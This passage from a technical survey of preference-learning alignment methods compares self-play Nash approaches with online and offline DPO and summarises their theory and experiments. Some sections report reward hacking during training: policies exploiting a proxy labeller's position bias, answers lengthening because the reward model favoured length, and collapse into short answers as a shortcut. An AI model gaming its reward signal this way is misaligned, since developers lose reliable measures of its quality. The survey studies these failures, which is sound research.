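| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% / 15.7% |

Training without self-play on three rounds' worth of prompts did about as well as one round of MPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that training with a general preference model risks "overfitting to the opponent". But MPO replaces both the opponent and the reference policy, and a separate run with a fixed reference also did clearly worse than full MPO. Some of the gain may therefore come from letting the model move further from its starting point.

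Cyclic preferences are an unlikely explanation. The researchers chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, and answers ranked on one dimension do not form cycles. They also ran four rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with general prompts, and the average score on six benchmarks rose only from 33.2 to 34.0.

Liu and colleagues ran a longer test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained for 18 rounds of about 10,000 prompts each, which took around 100 hours on eight graphics processors. In each round the model wrote five answers per prompt, and training used the best and the worst. COMAL updated its reference policy every six rounds, INPO kept it fixed, and iterative IPO updated it every round.

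| COMAL's opponent | COMAL's win rate, Llama 3 | COMAL's win rate, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| INPO, best checkpoint | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Iterative IPO, best checkpoint | 60.3% | 56.9% |

The Llama results favour COMAL for a reason unrelated to its reference policy. INPO and iterative IPO deteriorated sharply in round 7. COMAL avoided this by making its steps fifty times smaller after round 6, while each of the other runs kept one step size throughout. In the Qwen runs, every method used the same step size and none collapsed, so COMAL's lead of seven or eight points there is better evidence for the method.

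The collapse in round 7 doesn't look like circling either. It happened with INPO, whose fixed penalty should prevent circling when the steps are small, and it didn't happen in the Qwen runs. Liu and colleagues suspect that Llama's extensive earlier training had made the model more fragile. Self-play can also be unstable for other reasons, as with SPIN, which compares a model's answers with fixed human ones.

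In fact, the judge in this experiment could not produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues averaged the preference probabilities of two Bradley-Terry reward models, r₁ and r₂, to imitate disagreement between raters. The average exceeds one half exactly when

[r₁(y) − r₁(y')] + [r₂(y) − r₂(y')] > 0,

because σ(a) + σ(b) exceeds 1 exactly when a + b is positive. The averaged judge therefore prefers whichever answer has the higher total score, and total scores cannot form a cycle. The mixture isn't a Bradley-Terry model, so the choice of opponent can still matter, but the experiment cannot show that COMAL handles cyclic preferences better in a language model.

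The same judge supplied both the training signal and the win rates. When GPT-4 judged the Qwen models instead, iterative IPO scored slightly higher than COMAL on AlpacaEval (42.9 vs. 42.2) and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests (64.5 vs. 63.0). COMAL did keep the models' general abilities. The Llama version scored 77.5 on school math problems, compared with 77.0 for the starting model and 71.5 for iterative IPO.

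Zhou and colleagues included MPO in their test of EGPO on Gemma, training each method for ten passes over the data and keeping its two best checkpoints. EGPO beat the reference policy about 77% of the time and MPO did so 70–72% of the time, but EGPO won only 51–53% of their direct comparisons. Zhou and colleagues also report "non-transitive behavior" because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than it against the reference policy. These results do not form a cycle, because MPO beat Nash-MD and both beat the reference policy.

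ONPO has the clearest benchmark gains. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B Mistral model and an 8B Llama 3 model, using a pairwise preference model to choose the best and worst of eight answers.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral | Arena-Hard, Mistral | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 | Arena-Hard, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| SPPO | 33.1% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
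| INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 48.6% | 36.4% |

They attribute ONPO's lead to its better bound on the duality gap. But these benchmarks compare each model with one fixed opponent, so they do not measure how well the strongest rival would do against it. ONPO also fits two losses per round, while INPO fits one, and the extra training could explain some of the difference.

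### Solving the game for one prompt at a time

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) avoids the problem of averaging models by leaving the model unchanged. For each prompt, the method samples N answers and uses a preference model to compare every pair (2,016 pairs when N is 64). It then treats these comparisons as a small game, finds the equilibrium, and draws the final answer from it.

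One version, Best-of-Nash, computes the equilibrium exactly by linear programming. The other, Nash Mirror Descent, runs optimistic self-play on the list of answers and returns the average policy. Here a policy is just a list of N probabilities, so averaging takes almost no computation and the last iterate doesn't need to converge. The method also works on models that developers can use only through an interface, without access to the weights.

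With enough samples, Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error on the base model's answers and C is one divided by the base model's probability of giving the rarest possible answer. Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases in which no method can get the gap below about εC/3. For three equally likely answers, C is 3, so an error of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.45. Reaching that bound takes about 44 samples. For free text, C is so large that the bound is useful only if a few answers can represent all the others.

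The experiments tested both versions with 64 answers per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared the results with reference answers for 100 prompts from each data set, counting a draw as half a win.

| Data set | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
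| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

On summaries, both versions roughly matched a DPO model trained from the same base. With only 100 prompts per data set, the differences between the two versions are too small to interpret. The gains over the base model are much larger, but they come from choosing among 64 answers, and the results against reference answers do not show how much of them is due to using an equilibrium to choose.

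The method moves computation from training to use, since every new prompt needs its own samples and comparisons. It can also only choose among answers the base model already gives. Hosseini and colleagues note that if good answers are too rare to appear in the sample, the model still needs further training.

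## How much fixed comparisons can teach: coverage and sample counts

Rare answers are also a problem in training, though a milder one. If the best answer is rare in the data, few comparisons include it, so developers need many labels to learn how good it is.

### A rare best answer

Suppose μ gives answer A 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between B and C. Raters prefer A to either of the others 60% of the time and have no preference between B and C. These preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, so A is the best answer against every opponent.

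If both answers in a pair are independent draws from μ, about 2% of pairs compare A with another answer. A thousand pairs then contain about 20 such comparisons. With that many, the estimate of A's win rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, too large to distinguish 60% from 50%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points requires 600 comparisons with A, or about 30,000 pairs. If μ produced A half the time, 1,200 pairs would be enough.

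A simple measure of coverage is the largest ratio π*(y)/μ(y) over all answers, where π* is the target policy. If π* gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, the ratio is 50 for the first data policy. The ratio is 1 for a data policy identical to π*, and larger values mean worse coverage. This measure is too strict for language models, because any exact wording is improbable and a model can learn about one answer from similar ones. Most theorems therefore use finer measures that account for this generalisation.

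According to Raheja and Pochhi, Song and colleagues found that DPO and IPO on fixed data need coverage of every policy the model might become, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy.

### Label counts with fixed and fresh answers

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculate how many labels DPO needs with each kind of data. They assume that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the labeller chooses each winner with exactly the true probability, and that every policy has the form

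π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(θ · φ(y)).

Here φ(y) is a fixed list of features of the answer, and θ is the list of weights that training adjusts. Training a real language model also changes its features, so the theory applies to it only roughly.

The target is the usual RLHF policy, and the error ε is the distance between the learned weights and the target's. R limits the size of the weights, and therefore how far the target can be from the reference policy. C is the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance R of it, and it is never more than e^(2R). With τ about 1/R, the label counts are, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

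- fixed pairs from the starting model: at least C/ε² in the worst case
- fresh pairs from the current model: at most the larger of R²/ε² and C ln(R/ε).

For R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the fixed-pair formula multiplies C by 10,000 and the fresh-pair formula multiplies it by about 4.6. The overall reduction in labels is usually smaller than these multipliers suggest, because the fresh-pair formula also has a 1/ε² term, which C does not multiply. With R = 10 and C = 22,000, for example, the formulas give 220 million labels for fixed pairs and 1 million for fresh ones. The formulas also omit large constants. The batch size in the theorem includes a factor of 52e^(4τR), about 2,800 when τR = 1, and another factor that grows with the number of features.

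The lower bound applies to any method that learns from fixed pairs drawn from the starting model, not just DPO. The bound comes from hard cases in which the starting model nearly always gives the same answer, and the possible targets differ only in how much probability they give to answers the starting model almost never writes. Most pairs therefore carry no information about which target is correct. The error falls inversely with the square root of the number of useful pairs, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

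Because DPO's target under Bradley-Terry does not depend on who writes the pairs, the whole advantage of fresh answers here is statistical.

### Why each batch improves the next

Kim and colleagues analyse online DPO in rounds. The DPO loss on each batch of fresh pairs determines the next model, and the reference policy stays fixed. If the current weights are within r_k of the target, the next weights are, with high probability, within r_{k+1}, where

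r_{k+1}² = C(r_k)/m.

C(r) is the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance r, and m is the batch size divided by a constant. A smaller error improves coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. The table applies this rule with C(r) = e^(2r), the general upper bound, starting from r = 3 with m = 100.

| Round | Limit on the error | Coverage of the target by the current model |
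|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.3 |

The five rounds use m = 500 labeled pairs in total. If the starting model had written all of them, the limit on the error would be 0.90, and lowering it to 0.11 would take about 63 times as many labels. The error barely falls after the fourth round because coverage is already good and only a larger batch can reduce the remaining noise.

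This improvement requires a minimum batch size. In the example, if m is below about 45, the limit after the first round is larger than 3, so nothing guarantees that the second batch will be more informative than the first. In general, the threshold is proportional to C. Kim and colleagues regard a threshold of this kind as inevitable, because earlier work by Foster and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues showed that a learner starting from the reference policy may need about C samples before it learns anything useful. If the starting model writes the only good answer once in a million attempts, a batch of 10,000 pairs has a 2% chance of containing it.

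Unequal batches can require fewer samples than equal ones. If coverage worsens quickly enough with distance from the target, the batches can shrink after the first round, as long as a large final batch supplies the precision. The number of rounds then depends on R but not on ε.

### Tests of the theory, and a two-round design

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. In each of five rounds, a larger reward model labelled two new summaries per prompt. The offline version made five passes over the first round's pairs, so both versions used the same labeller and the same initial data. On average over five runs, the on-policy version kept improving, while the offline version levelled off early and then declined. But the on-policy version received five batches of labels instead of one, so the test does not measure how many labels on-policy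 training saves.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on general prompts. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0%. Preference distillation replaces DPO's win-or-loss labels with the preference probabilities implied by a reward model.

| Method | Fixed answers, three passes | Fresh answers, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
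| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% |

On-policy DPO did worse than offline DPO after one round of fresh answers and did better only in later rounds, as the theory would suggest. Other abilities changed little. The final scores on school maths problems were 76.5% for offline DPO and 77.3% for on-policy DPO, while offline DPO was slightly better on a test of truthfulness.

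Refreshing the answers did not keep improving every method. REBEL, which fits a policy to differences in reward, moves its reference policy to the latest model after each round. With a fixed reward model, K exact updates produce a policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(K r(y)/τ), which concentrates on the highest-scoring answer as K grows. REBEL's win rate rose to 43.8% in round 3 and fell to 42.9% by round 5. A version that subtracted some of the reward the policy had already absorbed was still improving in round 5, when its win rate reached 44.1%.

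To avoid most of the rounds, Kim and colleagues propose drawing half the data from the current model and half from a distribution designed before training. They choose the prompts and answers in that distribution so that no answer's score remains much more uncertain than the others. In the rare-answer example, the designed distribution would give A, B and C equal shares, and the proportion of all pairs that compare A with another answer would rise from 2% to roughly a quarter. In theory, the first round then produces a policy that covers the target well, and the second makes it precise. The number of labels needed grows with dR²/ε², where d is the number of features, and no longer depends on C.

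In theory, well-chosen data can therefore replace many rounds of self-generated data. Finding the design is difficult because it requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt. The experiments did not test the design.

### The comparisons an equilibrium needs

Self-play doesn't require fresh labels, since its preference model can be trained on a fixed set of comparisons. But an equilibrium policy is one that no other policy beats, so the data need to cover more than that policy's own answers.

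Suppose a data set shows that raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, but has no comparisons between A and C. Under Bradley-Terry, these two rates imply that raters would prefer A to C 94% of the time, so the best policy would always answer A. Without that assumption, raters might instead prefer C to A 90% of the time, as in the first three-answer game, and the equilibrium would be the mixture (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). A policy that always answers A would then lose to C 90% of the time. If Bradley-Terry does hold, a policy that plays the mixture loses to A 75% of the time. More labels on the other two pairs would not show whether raters prefer A or C.

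Such gaps arise easily when answers are rare. If μ produces A and C each 1% of the time, only one pair in 5,000 compares them.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that data containing the equilibrium are not, in general, enough to find it. They construct two games in which each player has two choices. The games differ only in the payoff for one combination of choices, which is 0 in one game and 1 in the other, and the data never include that combination. Both games' equilibria appear in the data, but no method can determine from the data which game is being played. Any pair of strategies a method outputs therefore has a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of the games, even with unlimited data.

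The data must therefore include the equilibrium policy's answers paired with every answer a rival could give. Cui and Du call this unilateral concentration, because one player keeps to the equilibrium while the other does anything. They prove that an algorithm can learn the equilibrium when this condition holds, and that no weaker coverage condition is enough in general. The data can leave out comparisons between two answers that the equilibrium never gives.

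### Pessimism about poorly measured answers

Even when the data include every necessary comparison, an answer that has been compared only a few times can look good by luck, and training will then favour it. Suppose answer A has won 13 of 20 comparisons (65%) and answer B has won 275 of 500 (55%). Subtracting two standard errors from each rate gives 44% for A and 51% for B. A pessimistic learner ranks the answers by these lower figures, so it chooses B.

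*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism to the preference game with a KL penalty. Its algorithm finds the preference model that best fits the data, then keeps that model and every other that makes similar predictions on the same data. It scores each policy by its worst result across those models and all possible opponents, and selects the policy with the best score. The selected policy's shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C now measures how well the data cover the equilibrium policy against any opponent.

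They doubt that C is small enough for this to work with language models. Bai and colleagues reported that during RLHF the average ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL of 456 between two Gemma chat models with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. These figures compare the probabilities of exact wordings, so they overstate the problem for a preference model that generalises well, but they show how much two ordinary models can differ.

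Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, prove that pessimism is unnecessary if the game has a KL penalty and the data meet the unilateral condition. Fitting the payoffs by least squares and solving the resulting game is then enough, and the duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Because of the penalty, a small error in the payoffs moves the equilibrium policy only a small distance, and the gap grows with the square of that distance. Errors in comparisons that do not involve the equilibrium policy cancel out.

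The faster rate depends on a reasonably strong penalty, because the bound contains a factor of 1/τ + 1/τ³, which is about 1,000 at τ = 0.1 and a million at τ = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the last iterate of penalised self-play on the fitted game has the same statistical guarantee, plus an optimisation error that shrinks with more steps.

### SPAC: self-play against a pessimistic critic

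Searching over every plausible preference model is impractical when the models are neural networks. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) proposes SPAC, a form of pessimism that requires less computation. The paper assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so SPAC looks for the highest-scoring policy rather than a Nash equilibrium. The policy's opponent is a critic that assigns the scores.

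Each round first sets the critic's scores for the policy's new answers as low as possible relative to the stored ones, while still fitting the labelled pairs. It then updates the policy towards answers that still score well. This method needs a pessimistic estimate only of the policy's average score, which is much easier to get than a separate lower limit for every answer.

As in DPO, the language model can serve as its own critic. Let h_t be the log-ratio gap measured from the current policy π_t, y a new answer from π_t, and y' a stored answer to the same prompt. The next policy minimises

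average of τ h_t(y, y') + λ × average of −log σ(τ h_t(y⁺, y⁻)).

The first term lowers the probability of the model's new answers, which need no labels, relative to the stored ones. The second term is the DPO loss on the labelled pairs. One round of SPAC is DPO when λ is very large and SPIN when λ = 0. SPIN treats all the model's own answers as losers.

Ji and colleagues prove that SPAC's shortfall from the best policy shrinks with 1/√n and 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The data need to cover only the best policy, because pessimism makes the model less likely to choose poorly covered alternatives. The guarantee applies to the average iterate and requires λ to grow with √n. In practice, a λ that large made training unstable, so the researchers set λ to 1 and passed the first term through a log-sigmoid to limit its influence.

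In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on its own answers and 60,000 labelled pairs, with a third of the pairs used in each of three rounds. Its average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 60.1 to 63.1, 64.4 and then 64.5. DPO on all the pairs reached 62.0. SPIN reached 62.7 after its first round and fell to 60.6 after its third. Each result comes from a single training run, and the tests measure general ability more than human preference. The results still show that a model can benefit from its own answers without new labels, provided the labelled pairs remain in the loss.

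### When self-play never finds the good answer

Fresh labels remove the dependence on a fixed data set, but they help only with answers that somebody samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that ordinary self-play can miss an important answer for a very long time. The proof constructs a game in which INPO, the penalised self-play method described earlier, keeps a duality gap above a fixed constant in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

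4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4τ)),

where n is the batch size. At τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this allows nearly 2 billion samples without useful progress. At τ = 0.1 it rules out almost nothing. The result is compatible with the fast convergence that Kim and colleagues prove, because their theorem requires batches larger than a threshold that can itself be exponential in R.

Under Bradley-Terry, XPO encourages exploration by adding a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the reference policy's typical answers, which shifts probability towards answers the model has rarely tried. In a game, the learner must also find rival answers that expose its weaknesses, which the current policy and the equilibrium may both rarely give.

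Ye and colleagues handle this by adding a second policy, the enhancer, which writes the answers whose comparison with the main policy's is most uncertain. The main policy plays the equilibrium of the current preference model. Because exact uncertainty is hard to compute for a neural network, their practical version samples four answers from the main policy and uses the winner of a small tournament. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat an offline IPO model 78% of the time, according to the preference model that had supplied the labels. This result gives little evidence about exploration, because a tournament selects the answers that look best rather than the most uncertain ones.

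ENPO, the method in *Efficient Exploration*, avoids solving a full game in every round. It trains an explorer to find answers on which the current policy differs most from alternatives that the data have not ruled out. It also adds a term that raises the probability of the model's own recent answers, which limits the size of each update. The guarantee no longer depends exponentially on 1/τ, but the number of comparisons in round t grows as t³.

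The paper's Llama 3 experiment, mentioned earlier, compared INPO with a lighter version of ENPO called DENPO. The table shows average scores.

| Step size | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45.8% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Twice the default | 44.2% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Four times | 39.6% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
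| Eight times | 26.8% | 47.9% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

Exploration brought no gain at the default step size. DENPO's advantage grew as larger steps made INPO deteriorate, so much of that advantage may come from the term that steadies the updates. INPO also raised the starting model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 28.6% to 45.8% with τ = 0.0025, even though the theorem leaves open the possibility of no progress at that setting for an astronomical number of samples. The model could evidently already find good answers to the prompts in this test.

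## Controlled experiments: fixed comparisons against fresh ones

Coverage theory predicts that a model learns more per label from its own fresh answers than from stored ones. This is hard to test because developers who switch to fresh answers usually also change the labeller, the number of labels or the loss. A few experiments keep most of these constant and vary mainly who wrote the answers and when.

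### One set of pairs, used in two ways

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss throughout *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four public collections of comparisons: summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. In place of human raters, they used a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to relabel every stored pair.

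In the offline runs, IPO trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. In the online runs, a proxy preference model of the same size as the policy was first trained on the same pairs. The policy then wrote fresh pairs at every step, the proxy labelled them, and IPO trained the policy on the labelled pairs. The golden model labelled none of the fresh answers, so the online runs had no extra information about its preferences, whereas in most reinforcement learning an online learner observes the true reward for whatever it tries. It would therefore have been reasonable to expect the online and offline runs to perform equally well.

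The golden model then judged each policy against one fixed, strong baseline. Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate against the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. They treated this divergence as a budget because two training runs of equal length can move a policy very different distances from the starting model.

Both kinds of run over-optimised. The win rate rose with KL, then fell as the policies kept fitting the proxy or the stored pairs at the expense of the golden model's preferences. But at a given KL the online policies generally did better, and their peak win rate was higher on all four tasks. The margin was wide for summaries and helpfulness and narrower for the other two.

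The offline curves pool results from three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting, so too little tuning of the offline runs does not explain this result. Earlier work had tuned the online setting extensively on summaries, which gave the online method some help on that task. The online runs also used more computation. The test prompts came from the training set, so the curves give no evidence about new prompts.

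Online training also exposed a weakness in the proxy labeller, which still slightly favoured one position in the pair even though the researchers had randomised the order during its training. When they labelled fresh answers in only one order, the policy exploited this bias. They fixed the problem by having the proxy judge each pair in both orders.

### Why the stored pairs did worse

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap, starting with coverage. An online run trains on a wider variety of answers than a stored set contains. They saved every pair from an online run, together with the proxy's labels, and trained new policies on the saved pairs. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run step by step. Training on the same pairs and labels in random order did little better than ordinary offline training on most tasks, though it came much closer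 to the online result on Chatbot Arena.

Performance held steady under light shuffling, then dropped sharply as the researchers shuffled the pairs more. The value of a pair therefore seems to depend on when the model trains on it. If the model is likely to write both answers at that point, comparing them corrects its current behavior. Thousands of steps earlier or later, the same comparison may concern answers that the model does not yet write or no longer writes.

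The quality of the stored answers was another possible explanation. To test this, the researchers had the final online policy write both answers in every pair and the golden model label them. Offline training on these much better answers improved the starting model only slightly.

That failure helps to separate the opponent's effect on the target from its effect on the data. The best reply to an equilibrium policy is that policy itself. If the online run had ended near its equilibrium, offline IPO on its answers would have had nearly the same target as online IPO and should have recovered a similar policy, but it did not come close. The argument is only approximate, because the online run had probably not reached its equilibrium, but it suggests that the data caused more of the failure than the target did. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory breaks down because it assumes that the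 data policy can produce every answer. If a policy writes only excellent answers, its data contains no comparisons involving the ordinary answers that the starting model writes.

A third possibility was that the proxy classified pairs more accurately than the offline policy. A policy can also classify pairs, since its log-ratio gap h is positive when it favours the first answer. Offline policies peaked at about 70% accuracy on the stored pairs, while the proxies reached 70–90%. The proxies were also more accurate on the answers from the online run. However, their accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the stored data, which may partly explain the over-optimisation.

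Yet accuracy on the stored pairs did not predict the quality of a policy's own answers. Online policies classified the pairs no better than chance but wrote better answers than the offline policies. Among the offline runs, those with higher accuracy did not have higher win rates. A policy can rank well without writing well because the offline loss rewards it for ranking the stored pairs correctly, regardless of how it distributes the rest of its probability. All the runs made the stored winning answers less likely, and the offline runs did so most. This is the displacement described earlier, and it means that offline policies improve indirectly, without becoming more likely to give the stored winning answers.

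None of the policies, including the online ones, could classify its own answers significantly better than chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an optimal IPO policy would rank every pair correctly, so all of these policies were probably far from optimal.

The fourth test replaced IPO with "Best-of-2", a loss that trains the model to imitate the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. Online training still beat offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the two were about equal. But with this loss, training on the shuffled pairs matched online training. The order of the pairs seems to matter mainly when the loss also makes some answers less likely. Imitating a good answer is useful at any point in training, but lowering the probability of an answer the model would never write achieves little and may shift probability to worse answers.

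The researchers also tried policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Larger policies reached higher peaks at a similar KL, and on two of three tasks the shuffled pairs came closer to the online result. The gap between online training and the original stored pairs closed more slowly. These models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the gap would disappear in much larger ones.

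### Staying close to the starting model

Having the starting model write at least one answer in each pair was the most useful change to the offline data. Tang and colleagues compared datasets whose answers came from the starting model, from an online policy after 800 steps, or from the same policy after 4,000 steps.

| Who wrote the two answers | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Stored pairs, similar to the starting model's answers | Good, and hard to beat |
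| Starting model and 800-step policy | Good, sometimes better than the stored pairs |
| 800-step policy and 4,000-step policy | Clearly worse |
| 4,000-step policy for both | Slightly better than no training |

A large quality gap within each pair was not enough, since the pairs comparing the 800-step policy with the 4,000-step policy also had one. Pairs that include the starting model's answers are on-policy when training begins, so they support at least one sound step of improvement. After that step, the model has changed and the pairs are no longer on-policy.

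### Refreshing the answers every few steps

Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that answers can be somewhat out of date. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how out of date they can be in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with the DPO loss. A separate copy of the model, the generator, wrote the answers, and the researchers varied how many training steps passed before they updated it to match the model in training. In the offline runs they never updated it, so the starting model wrote every answer.

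The experiments used two kinds of task. For mathematics problems, a program checked each final answer, and a pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect solution. For ordinary requests from a collection of ChatGPT conversations, a reward model scored several answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. The offline and online runs used the same checking program and reward model.

A checker and a reward model each give an answer a single score, so the best answer does not depend on the opponent. The experiment therefore tests the effect of fresh data and gives no evidence on whether a Nash equilibrium is a better target.

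The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two benchmarks of general requests. GPT-4-1106 judged AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Generator updated | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
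| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |

On the first three measures, offline training achieved roughly half the improvement of fully online training, and training with occasional updates achieved nearly all of it. On mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating at every step. The standard errors on Math500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the differences among the last rows mean little. Those errors reflect only repeated sampling from each trained model, and results might vary more across repeated training runs.

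Arena-Hard is a partial exception, with a seven-point gap between updating every 10 steps and updating every step. With GPT-4-1106 as the judge, the same two models scored within two points of each other, so the gap may be due to the choice of judge.

GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that rewards an answer for scoring above the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. It performed about as well as online DPO, reaching 58.1% on Math500 and 75.2% on AlpacaEval 2. The advantage of fresh answers therefore does not seem to depend on a particular loss. Kim and colleagues, whose theory covers models that refresh their answers in batches, would also expect batches to be enough.

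A difference in reference policies weakens the mathematics result. Lanchantin and colleagues replaced the reference policy each time they updated the generator in the online runs and those with occasional updates, but kept it fixed in the offline run. The offline model therefore had a tighter limit on how far it could move, which may explain some of its deficit. The comparison on general requests is cleaner because every run kept the original reference policy, and it also shows the larger gain.

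### What went wrong with fresh answers

Online runs were less stable. On the general requests, Lanchantin and colleagues found updates every 100 steps too unstable to use. That task had only 1,000 training prompts, so 100 steps was about three passes over the data. DPO runs often diverged suddenly. Raising a constant in the optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are tiny made this rarer.

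In mathematics, online runs with a fixed reference policy sometimes collapsed into very short answers, and their scores fell. At the start of training, the model's short solutions were more often correct than its long ones, so the model could learn brevity as a shortcut. Refreshing the reference policy made this collapse less likely. On general requests, answers instead grew longer, because the reward model scored longer answers higher. The researchers chose the final model using a length-adjusted reward, which avoided the most severe lengthening but did not remove the bias from training.

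The models' word choices also became much less varied during mathematics training in every run except the offline one. That exception may be an artefact, because the researchers measured variety in the answers used for training, which in the offline run came from the unchanged starting model. Adding a reward for variety did not reliably solve the problem.

Unlike in many offline DPO runs, however, the preferred answers did not become much less likely. Adding supervised training on the preferred answers, a common fix for falling likelihood, did not help here.

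Using fresh answers did not stop training on one kind of prompt from damaging other abilities. Online training on general requests alone cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0% because of what the reward model encouraged. A model trained on both kinds of prompt together reached 57.3%, and it also handled general requests better than the model trained only on those, scoring 57.1 against 50.4 on Arena-Hard.

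### The same number of labels

Fresh answers usually come with fresh labels, so an online run can do better just because it has more labels. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024, *BPO*) removed this advantage by giving every method the same total number of labelled pairs. They trained Gemma-2B and used one reward model both to label pairs and to measure how often the trained model's answers beat human-written ones. They averaged the results over three training runs.

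| Task, with DPO | Offline | Fresh answers, fixed reference | Fresh answers, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 72.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% |
| Helpfulness | 82.2% | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Harmlessness | 77.5% | 96.9% | 97.7% |

The middle column shows the effect of fresh answers alone, since it differs from the offline column only in the source of the answers. Fresh answers improved results on all three tasks without extra labels. With IPO, the gain on summaries was even larger, from 68.5% to 83.7%. Results on summaries and helpfulness also varied less between training runs than in offline training.

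In the last column, the reference policy is always the model that wrote the current pairs. On summaries, this change added more than twice as much as fresh answers had, but on harmlessness it added almost nothing. The paper explains the gain by arguing that a model should stay near the source of its training data. A further test supports this explanation, since a better but fixed reference policy did not produce the same gain. The size of the effect on summaries is a reason to take seriously the similar confound in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs.

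Xu and colleagues also varied the number of labelling rounds while keeping the total amount of labelling constant. With a moving reference policy, two rounds raised the win rate from 72.0% to 80.2% on summaries and from 82.2% to 89.1% on helpfulness. Two rounds are practical even for developers who rely on human raters.

The gains may be overstated because the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results. Updating the reference model at every step also made training collapse unless the researchers trained five sets of adapter weights together and merged them.

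### What the preference model contributes

Online methods nearly always use a separate preference or reward model, which standard offline DPO lacks. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that this accounts for much of the difference between them. In a set-up similar to that of Tang and colleagues, they used a large reward model to relabel a collection of dialogues and later to evaluate the results. Offline DPO trained on the relabelled pairs. Iterative DPO used them to train a preference model of the same size as the policy, then ran three rounds in which the policy generated new answers and the preference model selected the best and worst.

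A third method, DP3O, trains the preference model but generates no new answers. It blends each stored pair's win-or-loss label with the preference model's estimated probability. If fresh answers were all that mattered, DP3O would be no better than DPO.

The table gives results for Pythia 2.8B, an older open model. Each figure is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's answers and one against the preferred answers in the data. For the last two columns, the researchers deliberately reversed some of the labels.

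| Method | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
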